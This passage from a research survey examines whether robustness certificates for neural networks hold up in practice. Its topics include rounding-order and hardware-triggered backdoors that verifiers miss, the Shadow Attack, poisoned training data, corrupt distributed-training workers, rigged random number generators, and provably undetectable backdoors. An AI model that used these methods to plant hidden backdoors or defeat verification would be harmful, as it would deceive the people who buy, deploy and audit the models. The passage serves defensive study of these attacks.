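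Each format backdoor became active in exactly the format it was meant for. Szász and colleagues tested the order backdoors in eight environments on one desktop computer, combining two software libraries (PyTorch, and Flux for Julia), a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of them.

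| Backdoor responds to | Environments that activated it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of additions, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Number format | Those using the targeted format | 10 of 10 |

When a verifier missed a backdoor, it typically certified between 94 and 97 of the 100 images, as it did for the clean network. Changing the batch size alone could change how a network behaved. On the graphics processor with PyTorch, the network with the easiest backdoor got nearly every image wrong when it processed them one at a time, but worked normally when it processed ten at a time.

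These failures don't count equally against every verifier. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, a related tool, ignore rounding errors, so it is unsurprising that they missed the harder backdoors. DeepPoly and DeepZ, two bound-propagation verifiers designed to be sound in floating point, are a better test. They missed the format backdoor, but they did their calculations in double precision while the network misbehaves in single precision, and a careful user could match the two. The only other backdoor they missed was one that none of the eight environments activated. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order of operations a complex environment might use, so a practically sound verifier has to cover them all. That is the right standard for a guarantee, but it means the experiment is better at disproving the guarantee than at showing danger in practice.

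The attacker in this experiment must supply the weights and know enough about the victim's environment to choose a backdoor that will be active there but invisible to the verifier. The backdoors also rely on very large weights. Szász and colleagues wanted to show that the gap exists, and they concede that these backdoors are "quite obvious to detect".

### Different answers on different graphics cards

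*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that is harder to notice. It builds on the fact that different graphics processors add numbers in different orders. When two Nvidia processors calculated the same sum, whose true value is 1, the A100 gave about 0.99999994 and the H100 about 0.99999905.

They then altered three standard ImageNet classifiers so that one chosen image would get different labels on two devices. They tested every pair among five Nvidia setups, with 100 randomly chosen images per pair. The attack succeeded at least about 94% of the time, except on one pair that produced identical results for one of the classifiers. The altered classifiers kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

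The attacker must be able to change the model before deployment, for example by uploading it to a public platform, and must know that the victim uses more than one kind of device. The attacker gains very little, because each backdoor affects only images chosen in advance. Success rates stayed above 50% for up to four images per model, then fell sharply.

Möller and colleagues did not test verifiers, and this attack probably wouldn't produce false certificates at ordinary radii, because the chosen image ends up almost on the decision boundary, where a sound verifier should not certify it. The attack does threaten ordinary testing, since an engineer who checks the image on a development machine may see the correct label while the production system gives the wrong one. One step of further training on clean data removed most of the backdoors, leaving 6% working on one classifier and less than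 1% on the other two. Changing the batch size or lowering the precision removed them less reliably.

### Fixing the order

If the order of operations is fixed and known, interval arithmetic can follow it exactly, and the guarantee holds again. Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind to be sound in practice.

*TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations without identical hardware, lists several causes of variation in results: sums that run in a different order, software that merges several operations into one, and changes in scheduling. Engineers can use libraries that force reproducible results, but this takes considerable effort and makes computation much slower. A tool called FPRev can work out the order in which a given system adds numbers, so a verifier could at least follow the same order.

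### A limit that holds for any order

Murray avoids the need to know the order by using a limit on rounding error that is the same for all of them. When a computer adds n products, the total differs from the exact value by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

plus a negligible term for extremely small numbers. Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation, which is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the absolute values add up to about 2⁵⁴, and the limit is about 3 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 6. A certifier that uses this limit would treat the sum as anything from −5 to 7, which covers both possible answers.

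Murray applies the limit layer by layer and then checks that

margin − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

The margin comes from running the deployed network on the original input, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the idealized network. E₁ bounds how far rounding could have moved that margin, and E₂ bounds the same effect for every altered input in the ball. The check needs both because the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant, since rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

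In tests, the method rejected every false certificate Murray had obtained from the earlier exact-arithmetic certifier. It certified no images at the usual radii on the networks Murray had altered with large canceling constants, so an attacker who supplies such a network gets no certificate rather than a false one.

For honest networks, accounting for rounding lowers the share of certified inputs by an amount that depends heavily on the task. Murray trained a classifier for 62 kinds of handwritten characters with the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network. In the method's simplest mode, the loss was 1.16 percentage points on the handwriting task and 27.2 points on CIFAR-10. Much of the difference arises because CIFAR-10 inputs are larger relative to the certified radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. The loss also grows with layer width. On a physics data set,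 widening the layers from 128 to 1,024 units raised it from 0.42 to 5.93 points, although using measurements from a double-precision run recovered about four-fifths of it.

The formula also shows why the method fails in half precision, where u is 2⁻¹¹. For a sum over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the limit is already about 47% of the total absolute value, and later layers amplify it.

Murray's result is the most convincing answer to order dependence so far, but it covers only part of what happens on a graphics processor. The written proof allows any order of addition, but the computer-checked version assumes one fixed order. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified. Murray also leaves merged operations, hardware-specific routines and reduced-precision accelerators to future work. Winograd convolution, for example, transforms its inputs before multiplying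 them, so a bound that accounts only for reordered sums would not cover it. The certifier also can't process Szász and colleagues' networks, because those networks have convolutional layers.

### Fixed-point networks

Fixed-point arithmetic removes order dependence by storing each number as a whole number with an agreed scale, as when a shop records prices in cents. Computers add whole numbers exactly as long as the total fits in the available digits, so every order gives the same answer. Rounding happens only at known steps, such as rescaling after a multiplication, and the error at each step has a fixed limit. Szász and colleagues suggest that this could allow practically sound verification, citing a 2023 method by Lohar and colleagues for converting networks to fixed point, but they did not test it.

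Converting a network changes the function it computes, so the proof has to be about the converted version. Möller and colleagues point to earlier attacks in which quantizing a model, meaning storing its numbers with less precision, activated a backdoor. A certificate for the original model would not cover the quantized one. Other researchers have tried to bound the difference between a network and its quantized version, but Murray notes that their methods assume both run in exact arithmetic. Many quantized models also keep some floating-point steps. If a system stores its weights as small integers but adds in floating point, the order of the additions still affects the result.

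### Verifying the program itself

Another option is to verify the code instead of the idealized network. Software verifiers, which prove properties of ordinary computer programs, can reason about floating-point operations exactly as the code specifies them.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that software-level verification can catch. Some networks replace S-shaped functions called sigmoids with x / (1 + |x|), which takes less computation. This function should never decrease as x increases, but in single precision it sometimes does. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994.

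Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs, to test whether software verifiers can handle neural networks. The programs range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each has a property to check, which holds in 450 programs and fails in 462. They determined the right answer for most programs by construction, by trying every possible input, or by finding a counterexample. They then gave eight established tools up to 900 seconds of processor time per program.

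Most of the 7,296 runs were inconclusive, usually because the tool ran out of time or memory or encountered something it did not support. About 11% of runs gave a correct verdict and 3% a wrong one, so 225 of the 1,018 definite verdicts (about 22%) were wrong. All but 10 of these were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't create false confidence. The other 10 came from one tool, PeSCo, which declared unsafe programs safe.

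ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts, the most of any tool that made no mistakes. Everyone on Manino's team helps develop ESBMC, though they ran the public version unmodified. The later 2025 version solved 231 programs but got 10 wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

Size is the main obstacle. On average, the tools correctly solved 42% of the programs that contained a single layer with at most ten inputs, but below 10% in every category of whole networks. No tool solved any of the 35 programs taken from networks that model physical systems such as aircraft. Specialized neural network verifiers handle networks hundreds of times larger, but they do so by ignoring the details that make the code hard to verify.

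Those details can change the answer. Manino and colleagues translated some problems from the neural network verification competition into C, including 208 for which competitors had found counterexamples. For two of these, all the counterexamples failed in the C version.

Code verification suits small networks on simple chips, where the program fixes the order of operations. It is much further from covering large models on graphics processors, where the library and hardware determine that order at run time.

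### What a certificate would have to name

The files that verifiers normally receive do not contain enough information to identify a deployed network. Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, which lists the layers and weights. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, found that ONNX does not formally define what its operations compute. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence and refers readers to outside libraries such as PyTorch for some operations. ONNX also doesn't fix the order of additions. A working group has begun writing a stricter version for safety-related systems, but Cordeiro and colleagues describe its work as embryonic.

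A certificate for a deployed model would therefore have to specify what the file leaves out, starting with the hardware. Naming the chip may not be enough, because Möller and colleagues found that dividing an A100 into virtual devices, so that several users can share it, changed the results of two of their three classifiers.

The certificate would also have to name the software library and its version, including the routines for functions such as exponentials, which C leaves to each implementation. It would have to state the number format at every step and how the software handles extremely small values. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used library, replaces such values with zero in single and double precision but not in half precision, and offers no supported way to turn this off.

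Finally, the certificate would have to specify the order of operations and anything that affects it, such as the batch size, or be proved for every order. A certificate for one exact setup is easier to prove, but it may no longer hold after an engineer updates a driver or changes the batch size. Covering many setups would keep it valid after those changes, but the proof has to allow for more rounding error, so fewer inputs will be certified.

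## Does the certified set cover the changes attackers make?

A certificate can be true of the deployed network, even when rounding errors are taken into account, and still fail to protect it. The certified set may be too small and leave out changes that an attacker can make without anyone noticing. It may also be too large and include images whose true label has changed, which the classifier gets wrong if its output stays the same. Researchers have demonstrated both failures on image classifiers with valid certificates.

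### Large changes that are hard to see

Norms are a poor measure of what people notice. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values per pixel has 150,528 values. Brightening every value by one level out of 255 is practically invisible, but it moves the image an ℓ₂ distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. Brightening by two levels moves it about 3.04, just beyond the radius of 3.0 that Cohen and colleagues could certify for only 12% of their ImageNet sample. Such a change may be harmless, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

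Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for converting between norms. For an image with d values, an ℓ₂ certificate of radius R is guaranteed to cover ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change up to about 0.009, or 2.3 brightness levels.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack, which exploits this mismatch. Most attacks limit the norm of the change. The Shadow Attack instead penalizes features people tend to notice, such as a shift in overall color, abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The resulting change looks like soft shading and can be large in every norm. The attack also searches for an image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label, so that the defense will certify that label.

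An altered input can have a larger certified radius than the original, as the earlier linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 shows. The input (2, 1) had a certified radius of 1. Moving it three units straight across the boundary gives (0.2, −1.4), which has a score of −10 and a certified radius of 2. This certificate is correct because no input within two units of the new point has a different class, and the original input is three units away.

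On every test image that the smoothed classifiers were willing to label, the least restricted version of the attack found an altered image with a wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues compared the average certified radii of natural and attacked images:

| Data set | Noise σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
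| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

They summarize these results by saying that attacked images get larger radii on average. That is true for CIFAR-10, barely true for ImageNet at the lowest noise level, and false for ImageNet at the other two. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each ImageNet picture, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. The ImageNet results weaken only the further claim that attacked images look more trustworthy than natural ones, because a wrong label with a radius of 0.38 is still certified.

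The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which obtains ℓ∞ certificates from bound propagation. At a radius of 8/255, about 33% of the attacked images were certified with a wrong label, while only 28% to 29% of natural images were certified with the right one. At 2/255, the paper's results table implies a success rate of 46% to 50%, although the text gives roughly 15%. Ghiasi and colleagues use sample pictures, such as a black swan that the classifier labels as a hook, to show that the changes are inconspicuous. They report no test with viewers.

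### Rotations, patches and printed clothes

Rotating a picture by a few degrees changes the pixels along nearly every edge, which usually puts it far outside the norm balls that defenders certify. Fischer, Baader and Vechev therefore certified the rotation angle itself in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Their method classifies many randomly rotated copies of an image and uses the smoothing formula to calculate a certified range of angles. For an idealized rotation, with σ = 20° and a vote of 90% to 10%, the range would be about 26° in either direction. They certified rotations of up to 30° in either direction for half of the inputs from Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

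These certificates need assumptions that norm-ball certificates do not. Rotating a digital image requires blending neighboring pixels to fit the square grid, so rotating it back doesn't restore the original exactly. To bound the resulting error, Fischer and colleagues must assume a particular blending rule and a maximum angle. In one version of the method, they estimate the bound from training images, so it holds only with a certain probability and only for images from the same source. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who both rotates the image and changes the lighting. According to *GSmooth* (2022), earlier smoothing methods of this kind handled only simple transformations, such as rotating or shifting an image.

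Other certificates cover patches, which model an attacker who puts a sticker on an object. The patch can contain any pattern, but its size is limited. *CertMask* (2025), for example, assumes a single rectangular patch of known size at an unknown position. Researchers usually test such defenses with patches covering about 2% of the image, according to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025). A larger sticker or a second one is outside the certified set.

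A defense that helps against patches of one size can fail against larger ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, studied uncertified defenses for programs that detect people in pictures. Against patches of the usual size, one defense kept the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, above 53%, compared with 37% for an undefended detector. The same defense made no significant difference against patches 1.5 times as wide that the researchers had designed to attack it.

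Zhang and colleagues printed an adversarial pattern on cloth, had it made into a shirt and trousers, and filmed two people turning in a circle in these clothes. Without a defense, the detector missed the wearer in 96% of the images. It still missed the wearer in more than 64% with each of nine defenses, including training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. None of these defenses had a certificate, so the experiment doesn't refute one. But clothes that cover most of a person's body can easily fill more than 2% of a picture, so a typical patch certificate wouldn't apply to them.

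### When the true label changes inside the ball

Certifying a larger ball would cover more attacks, but it can also make a classifier ignore changes that alter the true label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with the cutoff at a brightness of 0.5. This makes it very robust to small ℓ∞ changes. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding gray strokes of brightness 0.4, the first step erases the strokes and the classifier still labels the image a 1. Jacobsen and colleagues call this an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning an altered input whose true label has changed while the classifier's output has not.

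The same five researchers then tested the idea in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They chose a published MNIST network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

The researchers altered digits in two ways, without using the network. A program found a similar-looking example of a different digit, lined it up with the original, and changed the original to resemble it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labeled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

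The labelers were reliable, since they were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. At a limit of 0.4, the program changed the digit that people saw in 37% of cases, and hand editing changed it in 88%. At 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%.

On the 100 images the program altered at 0.4, the certified network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

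The 12% figure reflects the radius more than this particular network. People saw a new digit in 88% of the handmade images, so any classifier that never changes its answer within 0.4, even one with a perfect certified score at that radius, would agree with them on about 12%.

Undefended networks made this mistake less often. At the 0.3 limit, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images whose digit had changed, while two networks built to be robust agreed on none. This comparison used only about 20 images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in a series of networks trained at increasing radii. The larger the ℓ∞ changes a network had learned to ignore, the less often it agreed with people about the altered digits.

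A radius of 0.4 is much larger than the limits typically used for other image collections. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or about 0.03, and the evidence there is weaker. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust network, which had no certificate, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labeled the altered versions of those images. Based on these labels, the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of those 727, most of the human labelers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

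Three labelers from the research team are a weak basis for a precise figure, and Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number. But if the labelers are even roughly right, a classifier certified at 8/255 on every CIFAR-10 image would have to mislabel some of the altered images. Changes of this size are also often visible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes human trials in which people correctly identified altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255.

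### Why changing the radius is not enough

Both failures occur because ordinary norms do not match human judgment. Tramèr and colleagues say a distance measure matches human judgment if every image with the same label as the original is closer to it than any image with a different label. In one example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ₂ distance of 19, but random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognize. A certified radius large enough to cover the noise would therefore also require the classifier to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

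Finding a better distance measure is just as hard as the original problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure with this property would give a perfect classifier, because the labeled example closest to a new image would always belong to the right class. Defenders therefore have to use approximations, and for each one they have to check what the certified set leaves out and what it wrongly includes.

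Training can reduce the second problem. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the networks agreed with people more often. Those trained to withstand large ℓ∞ changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

### Can a certificate reveal an attack?

A deployed system may receive an image that someone has already altered. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that the existence of a certificate cannot show whether this has happened, since a certificate of a given size may belong to a correct or an incorrect prediction. The certified distance might separate a clean image from the nearest attack, or an attacked image from its true class or from another wrong one.

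The Shadow Attack shows that this can happen. Certificates can still be useful for inputs of unknown origin, however, because distance is symmetric. Fischer and colleagues point out that if the received image is certified at radius R and the original was within R of it, the original would have received the same label. A certificate therefore rules out a changed label only if the alteration was smaller than R, which the certificate itself can't establish. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for an attacker known to stay within the limit.

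A small radius might still work as a warning sign, since attacked images often end up close to a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues note that no theory supports this. Ghiasi and colleagues' results suggest it would be unreliable. On CIFAR-10, attacked images had larger radii than natural ones, the opposite of what the warning sign requires. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, they had smaller radii on average (0.38 against 0.61), but both groups had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so many attacked images would look normal. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate. They also want to restrict access to certificates, because attackers can use them to guide a search.

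Some patch defenses mask different parts of an image and check whether the answer changes. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that if such a defense would certify the clean image, it will not certify any patched version that changes the underlying network's answer. The mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, which conflicts with the answer for the unmasked image.

MRCert, a method by Zhou and colleagues, uses up to four masks at a time to try to recover and certify the right label for a patched image. They attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide, which cover about 0.5% of the image. Among the patched pictures that the underlying network got wrong, MRCert gave 35.1% the right label with a certificate, while an earlier masking defense certified none. With patches 32 pixels wide, MRCert's rate was 24.8%. The guarantee assumes that every input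 is either clean or contains one patch of limited size, and that the network was right about the clean image.

### Did the certificates claim too much?

Defenders can reply that every certificate in these experiments stayed true and guaranteed only a stable answer within a stated set. Among their critics, Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificates for the images they attacked "technically correct", and Tramèr and colleagues say the same of the proof behind the 87% figure.

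The reply is a good answer to the Shadow Attack, which goes outside the threat model the defenders had stated in advance. But it also implies that the theorem provides security only if attackers make small changes in the chosen norm, which the proof cannot guarantee. A user who accepts a label because it comes with a certificate is assuming that attackers will stay within that limit, and this assumption needs its own evidence.

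It works less well against the edited digits, because those were inside the certified set. The 87% was also a claim about accuracy, since it treated the original label as correct for every image in the ball. The network's answers were as stable as the proof guaranteed, but many were wrong by human judgment. Defenders can fix this by certifying a smaller radius or reporting the figure as stability around correctly labeled images.

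Cullen and colleagues argue that nontechnical decision-makers may think a certificate protects against more than it does, particularly as these systems spread. They are responding to the view that certificates are a research tool for specialists, who understand their limits.

### What real attackers do

The Shadow Attack relies on gradients, which measure how a network's output responds to a small change in each input value. It is unclear whether criminals use gradient-based attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

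The researchers also obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal information. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. When they examined a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

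A 2021 contest gave similar results. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector while querying it as few times as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them.

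This evidence has gaps. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss attacks that produce a confident wrong answer, as the Shadow Attack aims to do. The incident database includes only failures that someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

Later work mostly supports their account. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats their finding that there is no concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients, and argues that outsiders rarely have the necessary access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. The threat models behind the six most studied attacks all applied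 somewhere in practice, but research often assumed that attackers had information they seldom get.

This makes the Shadow Attack less urgent as a practical danger, but it also weakens the case for norm-ball certificates. These certificates protect against tiny, carefully calculated changes, and researchers have found little sign that criminals use such changes. A certificate for one web page does not cover a newly designed phishing page, because the new page is not a small alteration of the certified one. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend starting from the whole system and from what each attack costs, including the attacker's labor. They reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defenses from leading security conferences and found that three gave a cost in money and none counted labor.

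## What if the attacker can tamper with what the certificate trusts?

Most of the attackers described so far altered an input, and a few supplied a network that exploited rounding errors. But a certified network also depends on its training data and the machines that trained it. Smoothing also needs a source of random numbers. An attacker who tampers with any of these can undermine the certificate before the network receives its first input.

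### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means altering training examples so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) tests whether poisoning can weaken smoothing certificates. The attacker can alter the training images of one class but not their labels. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, no pixel may change by more than 0.03 on CIFAR-10 or 0.1 on MNIST, so the images still look normal. The victim then trains a network from scratch, using one of three methods designed to produce large certified radii.

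The simplest method adds Gaussian noise to the training images. With σ = 0.25, poisoning reduced the average certified radius for CIFAR-10 ships from 0.52 to 0.06 and the smoothed classifier's accuracy on ships from 86% to 27%. The radius fell less with the other two methods, from 0.59 to 0.38 and from 0.50 to 0.27. Across both datasets and all noise levels, the average radius fell by 25% to 89%. Poison designed for one training method also worked against the others.

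A one-dimensional example shows how poisoning can shrink a radius. Suppose two classes have the same number of training examples, with all of the first class at −1 and all of the second at 1. A linear classifier fitted by least squares puts its boundary at the overall average, 0, so both classes have a radius of 1. If an attacker moves the first class's training examples to −1.4, the boundary moves to −0.2, and the radius of a clean input at −1 falls to 0.8.

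The smaller certificates are still true, because the poisoned networks are more fragile. For ships, the average change that a standard attack needed to fool the smoothed classifier fell from 1.75 to 0.13. A defender who has clean test images can therefore notice the problem by measuring the radii for each class, though this won't reveal the cause.

Some defenses offer a certificate against poisoning itself, which guarantees that a prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a stated number of training examples. One design splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. Suppose 250 classifiers vote 150 to 100. Each poisoned example affects only one part, so it can switch at most one vote. This means 24 poisoned examples cannot change the winner, but a 25th could produce a tie.

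The guarantee holds only if the attacker stays within that number. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so an attacker who can alter 1% of one class has 50 poisoned examples, twice what this vote can withstand. If the changes are invisible and the labels are correct, the defender has no direct way to count the poisoned examples.

### Dishonest participants in training

Large training jobs often divide the work among many machines, called workers. In each round, every worker trains on its own share of the data and sends updated parameters to a server, which averages them. A single worker that sends absurd values can ruin the average, so researchers designed robust aggregation rules to use instead of averaging. Trimmed Mean handles each parameter separately and averages only the values near the median. Krum uses the complete update from one worker, chosen because it is closest to its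 neighboring updates. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates and then applies Trimmed Mean to them. Trimmed Mean and Krum are meant to tolerate corruption of just under half the workers, and Bulyan just under a quarter.

The proofs behind these rules bound the spread of honest updates, and the rules assume that a harmful update lies well outside that spread. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an update can do harm without lying far outside it. Honest workers' updates vary enough to hide small, consistent shifts in many parameters at once. The attacker needs to control some of the workers, or only their connections to the server, and does not need to see anyone else's data.

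Baruch and colleagues trained small networks with 51 workers. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for two attacks. The first is meant to degrade the model, and the second plants a backdoor triggered by a pattern in the corner of the image.

| Aggregation rule | Relative loss of accuracy, about 20% of workers corrupt | Backdoor success rate, about 24% of workers corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7.3% |
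| Trimmed Mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging did best in both tests because the honest majority diluted the corrupt updates. Krum did worst because it can use a corrupt worker's update whole, and its accuracy fell by a third with only 5% of workers corrupt. Averaging is still unsafe, since cruder attacks defeat it easily, and on MNIST a stronger version of the backdoor attack succeeded against it every time.

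The backdoor lowered accuracy by between 4 and 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the three robust rules, and by less than one point on MNIST. A server operator training a model for a new task would have little reason to suspect an attack. Krum's theorem doesn't help here because it guarantees only that training will converge, and Bulyan's designers had already pointed out that training can converge to a useless model.

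### Rigged random numbers

All smoothing certificates, including Voráček and Hein's repaired version, need a trustworthy source of randomness. This is usually a pseudorandom number generator, a program that produces a random-looking sequence from a starting value. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) studies an attacker who can modify this program but not the model, the data or the input.

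Dahiya and colleagues made small changes to a widely used random number generator and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. They highlight a certified radius 81 times its proper size. With these settings, however, no radius can exceed about 0.80, even if every copy gets the same label, so that radius must have started below 0.01. More worryingly, the same version of the attack inflated the radius by at least half for 28% of the images whose predicted class stayed the same. They cite an ImageNet result from Cohen and colleagues, who found adversarial examples 17% of the time when they searched out to 1.5 times the certified radius, and 53% at twice the radius.

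The US standards agency NIST publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests for random number generators used in cryptography. The paper's results are more mixed than its abstract, which says that these tests fail to detect the attack. On sequences of a million bits, the version that produced the 81-fold error failed the simplest test, which compares the numbers of ones and zeros, in all 1,000 runs. The two subtlest versions were detectable only in sequences longer than about 100,000 bits, while NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for the tests that detected them.

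Checking the noise itself worked better. A standard test of whether 5,000 noise values follow a bell curve detected seven of the eight versions that Dahiya and colleagues tried. The undetected version more than doubled the radius for only 4% of images, so an attacker has to trade the size of the effect against the risk of discovery.

NIST's tests miss some of these changes because they are designed for cryptography, which mainly needs unpredictable bits, whereas smoothing needs noise with exactly the right distribution. Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the distribution that the application uses, with around 100,000 samples. They consider continuous testing impractical, since the NIST suite takes hours to run.

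### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it is sometimes impossible for a buyer to find a backdoor by inspecting the finished model. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few minor details. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model can tell this model from an honestly trained one.

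Their first theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Under this assumption, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the model. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, and seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help. An inspector who reads the weights might still notice the mechanism, since the construction isn't designed to hide it there.

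The second theorem covers inspectors who see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to models trained with random Fourier features, an older and simpler method that trains a linear classifier on top of one layer of random, untrained weights. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Quantum-resistant cryptography relies on the same kind of assumption. For an input with d features, the key holder has to change only about d^ε of them, where ε can be any positive number. With 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, that is about 10. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues have a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assuming it is hard to detect a faint pattern confined to a few unknown coordinates of noisy data (the sparse PCA problem).

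In both cases, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the code and the data is not enough.

### What the theorem means for certificates and buyers

Suppose a training algorithm always produced perfectly robust classifiers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor for this algorithm would produce a classifier with an adversarial example near every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

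A sound verifier would still issue no false certificates. But at any radius large enough to cover the backdoor's changes, an efficient one would have to refuse nearly all honest sellers' models along with the backdoored ones. Otherwise it could tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. A buyer could instead demand a mathematical proof that the seller ran the agreed training procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the buyer could supply. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. It also works only if the buyer already knows which procedure to ask for, so it is little help to someone paying for expertise.

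Further training does not reliably remove backdoors either. One step removed most of Möller and colleagues' hardware-triggered backdoors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights) leaves unchanged.

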